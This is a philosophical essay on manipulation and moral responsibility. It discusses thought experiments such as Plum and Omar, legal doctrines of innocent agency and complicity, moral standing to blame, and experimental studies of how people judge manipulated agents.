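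Buckareff thinks that Case 1 has the same structure. Plum intends to make up his mind about White, and the neuroscientists detect this and interfere so that he ends up intending to kill her. On Buckareff's account, an exercise of agency has to begin with an intention that the agent acquires in response to reasons, and the agent has to guide the process from there to its end. Plum begins the process but the neuroscientists guide it, so he doesn't exercise agency in forming the intention to kill and can't be responsible for deciding to. In Case 4 nobody takes over, so Plum makes the decision himself even if determinism is true.

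Outside help doesn't always have this effect. Buckareff allows that a man with brain damage could make his own decisions with the aid of an implant, or even of neuroscientists who had promised to help him achieve whatever he wanted. Plum's neuroscientists instead use him to get what they want.

This is convincing about Peacocke's neurophysiologist but less convincing about Plum. The neurophysiologist takes over after Peacocke has formed his intention, whereas Plum's neuroscientists make him more selfish before he considers his reasons and reaches a conclusion. Pereboom compares this to hearing that the home team has lost, which can make a person meaner for a while without stopping him from acting. Buckareff answers that nobody is using the news to guarantee a particular decision, but somebody could be. Suppose Plum's sister tells him the score because she knows it will make him refuse their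 brother a loan. Plum still refuses intentionally, even though she planned it.

Buckareff could reply that Plum responds to the score himself, whereas the neuroscientists act directly on his brain. But a stray radio signal could also act directly on his brain and make him more selfish at the same moment. Buckareff extends his argument to machines that carry out their designers' intentions, but nobody designed or intended the signal. His account therefore seems to imply that Plum decides for himself if the signal is an accident but not if someone sends it, even though his brain changes in the same way.

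The argument is also narrow, as Buckareff recognises, because he applies it only to direct manipulation. It doesn't apply to Bianca, who assesses Al's evidence and guides her own attack. It doesn't seem to apply to Sally either, who plans and carries out a murder after the psychologists have finished manipulating her. And if Plum's neuroscientists had groomed him as the older man groomed Owen, Plum would have made every decision himself.

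## What the manipulator answers for

Colm wants the man in the warehouse dead. He stays away and gets Dara to set the fire, either by deceiving her with forged papers or by having neuroscientists alter her. He is clearly to blame for manipulating her in either case, but it is less clear whether he is also to blame for the killing, which she carries out.

In a 1968 discussion of collective responsibility, Joel Feinberg insisted that "there can be no such thing as vicarious guilt". By guilt he meant fault, not the feeling of guilt. The landlord who promised to cover damage from his building's wiring has to pay for the ruined shop, but he isn't guilty of blowing it up. If Feinberg is right, Colm can't be at fault for the killing simply because Dara is. Any fault of Colm's has to lie in what he himself did or wanted.

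In *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, Blomberg (2023) argues that a person can be fully to blame for what someone else does freely and intentionally, as long as the blame rests on the person's own ill will. By "fully" he means that the person has no excuse and deserves blame in proportion to the badness they intended and foresaw. Others may be fully to blame as well.

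### A gun and a true story

Blomberg compares two killings. In one, Stringer wants Mouzone dead and shoots at him, knowing he has an 80 per cent chance of killing him. In the other, Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, while Omar thinks the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth because he wants Mouzone dead and knows what sort of man Omar is. He again has an 80 per cent chance of success. Omar could resist his desire for revenge, but he decides to shoot Mouzone and does so.

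Blomberg thinks Stringer is equally to blame for the killing in both cases. He argues that what a person directly controls is roughly his own decisions and the movements of his body. Stringer controls his finger on the trigger, or his lips when he talks to Omar, and after that the result depends on the world. Yet people blame a gunman for the death, not just for bending a finger. Blomberg explains this with a principle about someone who is to blame for an act partly because he intended and foresaw that it would probably cause a certain outcome. If the act does cause that outcome in roughly the way he expected, he is also to blame for the outcome and for bringing it about. The principle makes no exception for outcomes that depend on another person's decision.

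Some philosophers deny that anyone can be to blame for what he doesn't control, such as whether a bird flies into the path of the bullet. Blomberg assumes that they are wrong. But he points out that the two cases could be alike even if those philosophers are right, because in both Stringer would be to blame for trying to kill Mouzone.

Blomberg also argues that what Stringer says can cause Omar's decision even if Omar decides freely. Otherwise, he says, it would be hard to make sense of something as ordinary as asking for directions and getting an answer. He adds a comparison for readers who think a free decision must be undetermined. Suppose Stringer poisons Mouzone's food and Omar has the antidote. It is up to Omar whether the poison kills Mouzone, but if Omar keeps the antidote in his pocket, Stringer has still caused the death.

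A more serious objection comes from theories that measure responsibility by strength of control. Omar might have seen a police car outside Mouzone's house and gone home. Stringer's words are therefore less robustly connected with the death than Omar's decision is, and on Deery and Nahmias's theory only Omar is the source of the death. Blomberg answers that Stringer's responsibility depends on whether he can foresee the result, and that robust causes matter mainly because their effects are easier to foresee. His example is Diana, the goddess who designed Ernie's zygote. If she had designed Ernie to commit a murder, she would be to blame for it even if a tiny change in the background would have spoiled her plan, because she knew there would be no such change. Stringer can only make a good guess about what Omar will do, but a gunman can only make a good guess about whether his shot will hit,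 and he is still to blame if it does.

It is harder to say whether Stringer did anything wrong by telling the truth, since Omar perhaps had a right to know who killed the person he loved. If a friend had told him the same thing out of duty, while fearing what he might do, few people would call her a murderer. Blomberg can say that she isn't fully to blame because she didn't intend the death. But his argument requires that Stringer's act was wrong, and Stringer said exactly what the friend would have said, so Stringer's intention must be what made the act wrong. Philosophers who think that a bad intention can't make a permissible act wrong will reject this step. The argument is safer when the manipulator lies, since forging evidence against an innocent man is wrong in any case.

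### Why blame is not a fixed sum

Blomberg holds that even if Omar is fully to blame for killing Mouzone, that doesn't rule out blaming Stringer too. He rejects what he calls the "pie model" of blame, in which each wrong carries a fixed amount of blame for the wrongdoers to divide. Michael Zimmerman and others had rejected it before him.

A repair bill is a fixed sum, so if the warehouse costs £90,000 to rebuild and Colm pays £60,000, Dara owes at most £30,000. Blame is different, because how much a person deserves depends on what she wanted, knew and could control. Suppose Colm persuades Dara's two brothers to help her set the fire. If blame were a fixed sum, he could reduce his share by recruiting more people. He would also be less to blame for persuading Dara to commit murder than for using forged papers to trick her into setting the fire, because she would be innocent if tricked and so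 take no share. Both results are absurd, since he wants the same death and works just as hard for it in each case.

People can also be to blame for different aspects of the same killing. If Omar kills Mouzone with a brutality that Stringer had no reason to expect, only Omar is to blame for the brutality. Blomberg adds that Stringer may have committed another wrong, against Omar, by making him a murderer. Stringer would not have wronged Omar in this way if he had killed Mouzone himself, so a manipulator may have more to answer for than someone who kills directly.

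Usher's third condition seems to conflict with this, because it makes an agent less responsible the more firmly someone else controls her goals, as if blame passed from her to the controller. But consider Tess again, who steals a painting because a controller has put a device in her brain. Suppose the controller is a six-year-old boy who thinks he is playing a game. He controls her goals as firmly as an adult would, but he is hardly to blame for anything. If Tess were less to blame only because the controller had taken some of her blame, she would become more to blame again when we learned his age, which can't be right. Usher's condition doesn't imply this either, because it depends on how strong the control is, not on how guilty the controller is. If Tess is less to blame, it is because of what the device did to her.

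Renzo's Pre-emption Principle does let Al's liability displace Bianca's, but it doesn't make her any less responsible.

### Innocent agents and accomplices

Criminal lawyers distinguish sharply between two of Colm's methods. When he shows Dara forged papers, she doesn't know that anyone is in the building. She is an innocent agent, and lawyers treat Colm as committing the crime through her. When he persuades her that the man deserves to die, she is the killer, and he is an inciter or an accomplice.

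Section 2.06 of the Model Penal Code, a model for the criminal law of many American states, contains both categories. It makes a person accountable for a crime if he has the state of mind the crime requires and causes an "innocent or irresponsible" person to carry it out. It deals separately with accomplices, including people who solicit a crime because they want someone to commit it. The German Criminal Code makes a similar distinction between a perpetrator, who commits a crime himself or through another person (section 25), and an instigator, who intentionally gets someone else to commit an intentional crime (section 26).

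The line makes less difference to punishment than one might expect. Section 26 makes an instigator liable to the same punishment as a perpetrator. In England, a statute of 1861, quoted in Kaiserman's *Against Accomplice Liability* (2021), allows courts to punish anyone who counsels or procures an indictable offence as a principal offender. But an accomplice's guilt depends on someone else's crime. If Dara listens to Colm for months and then stays at home, Colm isn't an accomplice to a killing, though he may be guilty of incitement, which can be a crime even when it fails.

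H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in *Causation in the Law*, and Sanford Kadish, in "Complicity, Cause and Blame" (1985), connect the line with how lawyers think about causes. Lawyers readily say that a dropped match caused a fire, but they are reluctant to say that one person's words caused another's free and informed act, which they treat as the start of a new chain of causes. On this view, Colm causes the death if Dara doesn't know what she is doing, but not if she does. So without a separate law of complicity, he could escape punishment for the killing by persuading her openly.

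If Stringer can cause Omar to kill Mouzone, this reason for a separate law of complicity disappears. Kaiserman argues for abolishing accomplice liability, and Michael Moore and Saba Bazargan-Forward have argued, on grounds similar to Blomberg's, that it is superfluous. Blomberg allows that the lawyers' rule may be good policy. A court looks at a case from outside, after the event, and can seldom be sure what a speaker foresaw. Lies, threats and orders are usually evidence that he meant harm and could predict it, but a true statement is much weaker evidence. Blomberg knows of no legal system that would convict Stringer for telling Omar the truth. A system that did might also frighten journalists and witnesses who have good reasons for naming a murderer.

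### Iago's part in the murder

Othello is a difficult case for this division. Iago deceives him, but Othello isn't an innocent agent, because he knows he is killing Desdemona and means to do it. So Othello is a murderer, and Iago seems to be an inciter.

In the play, Iago's responsibility for Desdemona's death is easy to establish because he does more than lie. When Othello asks for poison, Iago tells him to strangle Desdemona in her bed instead. A more cautious Iago might want her dead but only plant the handkerchief, let Othello draw his own conclusions and never mention killing. It would be harder to call him an inciter because he hasn't asked for a murder, and Othello is too guilty to be his innocent agent. Yet he seems no less to blame for her death than if he had asked for it.

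Blomberg discusses a case with the same structure. The person Omar loved died in an accident, but Stringer gives Omar fabricated evidence that Mouzone was the murderer, and Omar kills Mouzone. According to Blomberg, an American court could convict Stringer of instigating murder, and a German court could convict him as a perpetrator along with Omar, under the doctrine of "the perpetrator behind the perpetrator".

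To explain the doctrine, Blomberg quotes an example from the legal scholars Kai Ambos and Stefanie Bock. A man knows that a killer is looking for a particular victim. He points to a passer-by and falsely says that this is the victim, and the killer shoots the passer-by. The killer is guilty of murder, because he meant to kill the person in front of him. The man who pointed has also killed the passer-by, through a killer who didn't know whom he was shooting. Blomberg reasons that if someone can commit murder by redirecting a killer's intention, Stringer can commit murder by creating one.

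The cautious Iago creates an intention too. The comparison with the man who pointed isn't exact, since Othello kills the woman he means to kill. But that man determined only who would die, while Iago determined whether anyone would, so it is hard to see why Iago should be less to blame.

Iago's lies may make Othello somewhat less to blame, but that doesn't make Iago more to blame. If Desdemona really had been unfaithful, and Iago had told Othello so to get her killed, Othello would lose whatever excuse the lies gave him. On Blomberg's account, Iago would be just as much to blame for her death, though he wouldn't also have slandered her.

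Courts sometimes accept that two people can be guilty of the same killing to different degrees. In the common-law tradition, provocation can reduce a killing from murder to manslaughter. If Othello qualified for this reduction, there would be no reason to extend it to Iago, who stayed calm throughout. Under the Model Penal Code, a court may convict an accomplice even if the person who carried out the crime was guilty of a different degree of it.

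### When the will is not left free

Glanville Williams, a scholar of criminal law whom Blomberg quotes, described the conditions under which a second person replaces the first as "the responsible actor". The second person must be old enough, of sound mind, and fully aware of what she is doing, and she must not be acting under intimidation or other pressure that the first person has caused. The rule rests on the assumption that someone who meets these conditions was free to reject whatever the first person suggested. This is a fair assumption about Dara after months of open argument.

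That is a bad assumption about Dara after the neuroscientists have altered her. She is an adult, she knows what the fire will do, and nobody is threatening her. Unless a court finds her mind unsound, she meets all of Williams's conditions and replaces Colm as the responsible actor. The conditions cover her knowledge and the pressure on her, but not where her ends came from. Legal tests of insanity may not help, because they usually depend on mental illness and on whether the defendant knew what she was doing and that it was wrong, and Dara could know both without caring.

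A court could instead call Dara "irresponsible", the Model Penal Code's word, and treat Colm as having killed through her, as it would if he had used a small child. This would stretch the word's meaning, but for a good reason. Blomberg gives a set of conditions that are meant to be enough together for responsibility, and one is that the agent's values didn't come from manipulation that bypassed her reasoning. Dara doesn't meet this condition, but the man who hired the neuroscientists does.

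Courts are unlikely to see a case involving neuroscientists like these, but they do see cases like that of Owen, the lonely student whom an older man drew into a violent group over two years. When Owen sets fire to the official's car, he is an adult of sound mind who knows what he is doing, and we can suppose that nobody is threatening him. By Williams's conditions, he is the responsible actor and the older man is at most an inciter or accomplice. Yet most of the older man's influence came long before the attack, when he was cutting Owen off from anyone who might have disagreed. A judge could give Owen a lighter sentence because of this, but that would treat the two years only as a reason for mercy towards Owen, when they are also a large part of what the older man did.

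How much the older man answers for depends on what he intended and foresaw. If he planned the attack from the beginning, on Blomberg's account he is fully to blame for it, however much blame Owen deserves. He may also be to blame for turning someone who disliked violence into a killer. If he wanted only a loyal follower and Owen thought of the attack himself, the older man may have been reckless. Blomberg thinks that someone who recklessly brings about another person's wrongdoing is less than fully to blame for it. The older man could still deserve a great deal of blame if he had spent two years teaching Owen to admire violence.

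### Whether Iago may blame Othello

Even if Othello deserves blame, it would be outrageous for Iago to blame him. Philosophers say that Iago lacks the moral standing to do so, meaning that blame from him would be unfair even if deserved. King (2015), in *Manipulation Arguments and the Moral Standing to Blame*, describes a television advertisement in which a father shouts at his teenage son about a box of drugs, and the son shouts back that he learned to use drugs by watching his father. The son may well be to blame, but his father is in a poor position to say so.

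Todd (2012), in *Manipulation and Moral Standing*, turned this idea into an argument against compatibilism. Incompatibilists usually ask whether we may blame an agent whose life someone else has designed, but Todd asks whether the designer may blame the agent. In the version that King examines, God has written the script for a deterministic world, and Ernie murders someone for selfish ends exactly as the script requires. Ernie meets all the conditions for responsibility that compatibilists have proposed, yet it seems wrong for God to blame him for playing his part perfectly. Todd thinks the best explanation is that incompatibilism is true and Ernie isn't to blame.

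Todd argues against the obvious compatibilist answer, which is that Ernie is to blame but God lacks the standing to blame him. In Todd's view, being involved in someone's wrongdoing removes the standing to blame the wrongdoer only if the involvement was itself wrong or reduced the wrongdoer's free will. God did nothing wrong in the story, because the script produces the best possible world. And compatibilists can't say that the script reduced Ernie's free will without giving up their own view.

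King replies that involvement can undermine standing in other ways. Linus is trying to lose weight and has a weakness for sweets. His friend Charlie, who knows this, takes him to dinner next door to an ice cream shop, and Linus gives in. Linus's family may reproach him for breaking his resolution, but Charlie can't fairly do so. Charlie needn't have done anything wrong, since he might have thought it important for Linus to face temptation. Pointing out that Linus has free will wouldn't help Charlie either. Todd could answer that Charlie was at least thoughtless, and King grants that Charlie may have been a bit unkind. A clearer example would be a police officer who, for good reasons, leaves a bicycle unlocked to catch a thief. She may arrest the man who takes it, but it would be odd for her to tell him that his dishonesty hurt her.

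King's other argument is more persuasive. If Ernie weren't to blame, it would be a mistake for anyone to blame him. But blame from God seems especially objectionable, and the natural explanation is that God planned what Ernie did. An incompatibilist can reply that blame from the rest of us would also be a mistake, and that God's role makes the mistake more obvious. Still, the compatibilist no longer has to accept that Ernie is blameless to explain what is wrong with God's blame. Todd, in *Does God have the moral standing to blame?*, also considers a God who leaves people's choices open, and contends that such a God may have the standing to blame them. Incompatibilists can explain this by saying that these people may be free in the sense they require, and compatibilists by saying that God would be less involved in what people do.

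A person can contribute to a wrong and still have the standing to blame the wrongdoer. Iago's wife Emilia picked up the handkerchief and gave it to him without knowing what he would do with it. When she finds Desdemona dying, she blames Othello bitterly, and nobody thinks she has lost the right to do so. Iago knew what the handkerchief was for, so he can't fairly blame Othello. But his lack of standing doesn't excuse Othello, and Emilia can blame Othello before Iago's guilt is settled.

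## How people judge manipulated agents in experiments

Philosophers who write about manipulated killers such as Sally and Plum often appeal to what most people would say about them. Researchers have tested these claims by giving people short stories and asking how much they agree with statements about blame, free will and responsibility.

### The tourist and the businessman

In *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, Murray and Lombrozo (2017) ran seven experiments, each with 480 paid online workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The experiments used six stories with the same structure. In one, Cedric is having breakfast in Manhattan, across from a businessman. A tourist who wants Cedric dead drops a pill from the top of a skyscraper into the businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperately want to kill someone.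 He jumps up and knocks the table over to kill Cedric, who hits his head and dies, as the tourist foresaw.

In the comparison version, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, which splashes the businessman. He would rather kill someone than be scalded, so he jumps up and kills Cedric in the same way, again intentionally. Each participant read one version and rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Murray and Lombrozo averaged the ratings for causation, free will, moral responsibility and blame into a single score. Across the six stories, the second person in the chain (such as the businessman) scored 5.74 when an animal or object triggered his action and 3.52 when a manipulator did.

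A tourist with a plan differs from a pigeon in many ways, so the other experiments added the differences one at a time. The table gives the second person's average score. His scores are lower in Experiments 2 to 4 because he doesn't intend the death in those experiments.

| Experiment | What the first person adds | Second person's score without it | Second person's score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
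| 1 | Everything at once, compared with an animal or object | 5.74 | 3.52 |
| 2 | Being human | 2.77 | 2.75 |
| 3 | Acting on purpose, with no idea of the effects | 3.96 | 3.63 |
| 4 | Foreseeing what the second person will do | 3.92 | 4.20 |
| 5 | Intending the second person's act | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| 6 | Intending the death as well | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| 7 | Bypassing the second person's reasoning | 5.42 | 3.63 |

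Murray and Lombrozo found no significant effect on the second person's responsibility ratings in Experiments 2 to 4, though the result of Experiment 3 was close to significant (p = 0.057), and they say there may be a small effect. Intending the second person's act and intending the death each lowered his rating a little, but bypassing lowered it much more. Bypassing explained about 13 per cent of the variation in scores that the other factors did not explain, compared with about 2 per cent for the intention added in Experiment 5.

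Murray and Lombrozo also asked how responsible the first person was. In Experiments 1, 5 and 6, participants held him slightly less responsible when the second person intended the death. The second person can't have influenced what the first did earlier, so this can't be an effect of manipulation. It seems that when two people in a chain of events intend the same death, each looks a little less responsible for it. The first person lowered the second person's score significantly more than the second lowered the first's only in the experiments with bypassing, so Murray and Lombrozo concluded that bypassing is what sets manipulation apart.

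Murray and Lombrozo's explanation resembles Usher's theory of robust causation. The more of the causal chain a person intends, the more robustly the outcome depends on him, and the less it depends on anyone else. Usher uses this idea to explain who is responsible, while Murray and Lombrozo use it to explain how people decide who is responsible.

They also use the results against manipulation arguments. When the second person intended the death, his average score fell below the midpoint of the scale only if someone had bypassed his reasoning. Determinism doesn't bypass anyone's reasoning, so they think a manipulation argument must use either a case that differs from ordinary determinism or one in which people still hold the agent responsible. This is a strong reply to arguments that start from brain surgery. Because scores also fell in Experiments 5 and 6, it is weaker against Todd, who thinks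 incompatibilists need only show that manipulated agents are less to blame than usual.

The two versions of Experiment 7 differ in more than bypassing. In the version without bypassing, the tourist drops a nut because he knows the businessman would rather kill than be scalded. Like Renzo's commander with his human shields, the tourist changes only the circumstances and relies on priorities the businessman already has. In the other version, the drug bypasses the businessman's reasoning and also gives him a new wish to kill. Because he wants to kill "desperately", some participants may also have thought he couldn't resist. Any of these differences could explain the lower score. The experiment doesn't test the effect of false beliefs, because nobody deceives the businessman in either version.

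### A government that plans a famine

In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw varied a third party's intentions without altering the agents' ends. In their main story, a government destroys farm machinery and burns food stores, leaving the people of the city hungry. A group of industrial workers hears on the government's news channel that a village has plenty of food, so they raid the village and kill innocent people. In one version, the government has planned all of this to start a war. In the other, it destroys the food by accident and is appalled by the result. In both versions, the workers are equally hungry and know nothing about any plan.

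In the first study, with 78 participants, average blame for the workers was 5.32 after the accident and 4.35 when the government had planned the raid, a moderate difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Blame for the government rose from 5.05 to 6.27.

Phillips and Shaw found that the fixed-sum model of blame, which Blomberg rejects, doesn't explain their participants' judgements well. In a study with 405 people and four stories, they measured how wrongly participants thought the third party had acted and how far they thought it had made the agents act. Participants blamed the agents about 0.73 points less when the third party had planned their act. Phillips and Shaw then used a statistical method called mediation analysis to estimate how much of this drop passed through each judgement. About two-thirds passed through the judgement that the third party had made the agents act, and there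 was no significant effect through the judgement that it had acted wrongly.

Participants might have assumed that a government trying to cause a raid would cause a worse famine. Phillips and Shaw tested this with another 300 people. Some rated how much the situation had caused the act, and their answers were similar in both versions. Others rated how much the third party had made the agents act, and their ratings averaged 5.27 when the third party had planned the act and 3.51 when it hadn't. People seem to think the workers are under the government's control because the government wanted the raid, even though the workers face the same situation either way.

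One person's intention to bring about a harm doesn't always reduce the blame people assign to someone else who contributes to it. Phillips and Shaw discuss a study by Lagnado and Channon in which a woman gives her sick husband an overdose and calls an ambulance, but the ambulance centre ignores the call. Participants didn't blame the centre any less when the overdose was deliberate. Phillips and Shaw suggest that this is because the wife wanted her husband to die but didn't plan for the centre to ignore her call.

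Phillips and Shaw tried to confirm that the government's intention must match the workers' act by having the workers raid a different village from the one the government intended. Among 334 participants, blame for the workers was slightly higher when they raided the other village (4.27) than when they raided the intended one (3.89). But the workers had heard that the intended village had food, and they had no reason in the story to think the other one did. Participants might well have blamed them more for killing villagers there, whatever the government intended.

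The evidence about causation also has a weakness, because people who have already decided to excuse the workers may then be more willing to say that the government made them do it. Phillips and Shaw tested this reverse order in a study with 123 people, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. Their preferred order, in which the judgement about causation comes first, was only narrowly significant in the same study. The later studies give firmer support for a link between the two judgements, but they don't show which comes first.

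Adam Feltz (2013) found a related effect with more drastic interference. As Murray and Lombrozo report, he tested Pereboom's four cases, and people's ratings of free will, responsibility and blame differed across all of them. The average rating fell below the midpoint only when neuroscientists manipulated the agent directly. Ratings of responsibility fell significantly less when a brain tumour replaced the manipulator.

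People apparently care whether somebody chose what the agent would do. This fits poorly with the bypassing view, on which Natalie is excused as fully as Sally, and with the view of Pereboom, who also thinks that such a choice makes no difference to responsibility.

### Bill and Dr Z

*What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* (Sripada 2011) reports the study that comes closest to separating ends from means. Its 240 participants read about Bill, who hates a woman called Mrs White. He thinks carefully about his desires and values, decides to kill her, does so, and wholeheartedly endorses what he has done. Half of the participants read that Dr Z, an expert in indoctrination, had taken Bill from an orphanage as an infant and arranged his whole upbringing so that he would want her dead. The others read that another family adopted Bill before Dr Z could start, and that Bill came to hate her by chance.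 In the first group, 36 per cent agreed that Bill killed her of his own free will, compared with 91 per cent in the second.

Sripada asked participants about two kinds of damage Dr Z might have done. The first was corrupted information, which covered whether Bill had acted on false information about Mrs White, had never learned why killing is wrong, or knew of no non-violent alternatives. The second was a conflict between the killing and Bill's deep self, meaning what he truly wanted or was like deep down. The first mostly concerns means and the second concerns ends. A statistical model that combined them into a single kind of impairment fitted the answers worse, which suggests that people distinguished between them to some extent.

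In Sripada's preferred model, the two kinds of damage together accounted for 82 per cent of the effect of manipulation on judgements of free will, and the remaining effect was not statistically significant. Sripada concluded that people call Bill unfree because they think his mind has been damaged, which compatibilists can accept, not because he lacks ultimate control over what he became.

But Sripada measured the two kinds of damage without varying them separately. Bill has the same end in every version, and the original story doesn't specify whether Dr Z lied to him, so participants had to guess. A follow-up with 120 people came closer to changing one without the other. It added a paragraph explaining that Bill had learned right from wrong and knew the truth about Mrs White, but that his core values permitted killing her. Average agreement fell from 63 to 30 per cent for the statements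 about corrupted information, but only from 38 to 32 per cent for those about his deep self. Yet the share of participants who thought he had killed her of his own free will rose from 36 to 66 per cent.

This suggests that people had excused Bill in large part because they assumed he didn't know certain things. Once those assumptions were corrected, people judged him considerably freer, even though Dr Z had still given him the end. However, the paragraph also told them that Bill was not a robot and had no irresistible impulse, and either statement could have changed their minds. Fewer people called him free than in the version without manipulation, so lack of information may not have been the only reason they excused him.

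In *Outsourcing the deep self*, Björnsson objected to the statements Sripada had used. One was that the real Bill didn't truly want to kill Mrs White and "killed only because Dr. Z wanted him to". Someone could agree with this because they thought Dr Z controlled Bill, without having any opinion about Bill's deeper values. Björnsson removed the references to Dr Z from these statements and replaced a statement about control with one about whether Bill deserved punishment. He then repeated the study with 361 people and analysed the responses of the 301 who answered two comprehension questions correctly.

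This time, 43 per cent of the effect of manipulation didn't pass through either kind of damage. Björnsson also asked whether factors outside Bill's control ultimately explained the killing, and average agreement was 4.9 out of 7 with manipulation and 2.1 without. When he compared possible causal orders, models in which judgements about Bill's deep self came before judgements about his responsibility fitted much worse than the best alternatives. He concluded that people seem to decide on other grounds that Bill is less responsible, and then infer that he didn't really want to do it.

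If that is right, asking what someone wants "deep down" is a poor way to find out whether people think an end is her own. Björnsson cites other research in which people tended to see a person's feelings and beliefs as part of her true self when they approved of them. A participant who thinks everyone is decent underneath will think the killing doesn't reflect who Bill really is, wherever his hatred came from.

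Björnsson takes his results as support for incompatibilism, but he admits that people may instead have been responding to the deliberate interference or to the bypassing of Bill's reasoning. A compatibilist could accept either as an excuse. Manipulation also reduced the ratings only modestly. On the combined measure of free will, responsibility and deserved punishment, Bill averaged 5.1 when manipulated and 6.6 when not. Björnsson suggests that the average might fall further if the story made it clear that Dr Z's methods fully determined what Bill did. He notes that the averages in Feltz's explicitly deterministic stories were 4.28 for indirect manipulation and 4.91 for cultural training. Although the average fell only modestly in Björnsson's own study, the share of people who strongly agreed with all three statements fell from 51 to 7 per cent.

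### What a clean test would need

None of these experiments varies ends and means independently. A better one would use one killing and one manipulator, and vary separately what he changes and how he changes it. Suppose Nora shoots Felix, knowing that the shot will kill him, because a man who wants Felix dead has influenced her in one of these ways:

| | Working through her reasoning | Bypassing her reasoning |
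|---|---|---|
| **False belief** | Forged letters convince her that Felix is about to poison the town's water | A brain implant gives her a false memory of hearing him plan it |
| **New end** | Two years of selective but true stories bring her to want Felix dead | A brain implant makes her want Felix dead overnight |

If people mainly excuse bypassing, they should hold Nora less responsible in both implant stories than in the corresponding stories without implants. If they mainly excuse implanted ends, they should hold her less responsible in the bottom row than in the top row. Each story should specify that Nora could have resisted and that the method usually works, so that participants don't assume an implant is irresistible or more reliable than a forgery. Another set of stories could replace the manipulator with an accident, such as a clerk's honest mistake or a fault in a medical implant,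 to show whether the manipulator's intention matters equally in all four stories.

The false beliefs in the table make the shooting look justified, but the new ends don't. People might excuse Nora for trying to save the town, whether or not her ends were her own. The experiment should also include a false belief that wouldn't justify killing anyone. For example, Nora might already be vengeful enough to kill a man for cheating her sister, and forged letters might convince her that Felix had done so. Her position would then be closer to Othello's. If people hardly excused her then, they would be treating the false belief as an excuse only when it gave her a good reason to act.

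Researchers should also analyse answers about free will, responsibility and blame separately. Murray and Lombrozo had good statistical grounds for averaging them, but they acknowledge that the judgements might differ in other cases. This seems likely when an agent has been deceived. Many people might say that Nora shot Felix of her own free will but deserves no blame, because she had every reason to think he was about to poison the town.

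### Are such judgements evidence?

Even a perfect experiment would only show what people think about Nora, and the majority could be wrong. One reason to take their judgements seriously is that philosophers already rely on intuitions about such cases. Sripada argues that incompatibilists can't easily do without these intuitions. Incompatibilists could argue more generally that nobody is responsible in a deterministic world, but that argument would apply equally to agents whom nobody had manipulated, and the stories about neuroscientists would add nothing to it.

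Another reason to consult people who aren't philosophers, according to Björnsson, is that philosophers disagree about these cases and their theories may influence which details they notice. People without a theory to defend provide a check on that influence. Responsibility also matters outside philosophy, so a theory that conflicts with nearly everyone's considered judgement ought to explain why that judgement is mistaken.

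Participants may misunderstand a strange story read once for a small payment. Murray and Lombrozo excluded between 121 and 202 people from each experiment, most for failing comprehension questions or using a repeated internet address. As Sripada points out, people are also often bad at identifying what their judgements depend on, though philosophers have this problem too.

A more basic difficulty is that philosophers may disagree about whether people's judgements are correct. People blame Phillips and Shaw's workers less when the famine was part of a secret plan. A philosopher such as Robyn Repko Waller, who thinks a manipulator's intention can reduce an agent's blame, can take this as support. A defender of the bypassing view can call the judgement a mistake, since the workers were equally hungry and did the same thing for the same reasons in both cases. Both can accept the experimental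 result, so they need a further argument to decide which of them is right.

For some purposes, we need to know how people assign responsibility. Phillips and Shaw suggest that jurors might blame a defendant less if the police created a temptation in order to get someone to commit a crime than if they created the same temptation by accident. A defence lawyer would want to know this even if she thought the jurors were being unreasonable.

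A judgement is better evidence about responsibility itself if people still hold it after seeing what it depends on. These experiments can't show whether people would keep their judgements, because each participant read only one version of a story. Researchers could show the same person both versions of the famine story and ask whether the workers are less to blame when the government planned the famine. Some people would probably say yes, because the government was using the workers. Others might decide that the workers are equally to blame in both versions, and change one of their answers.
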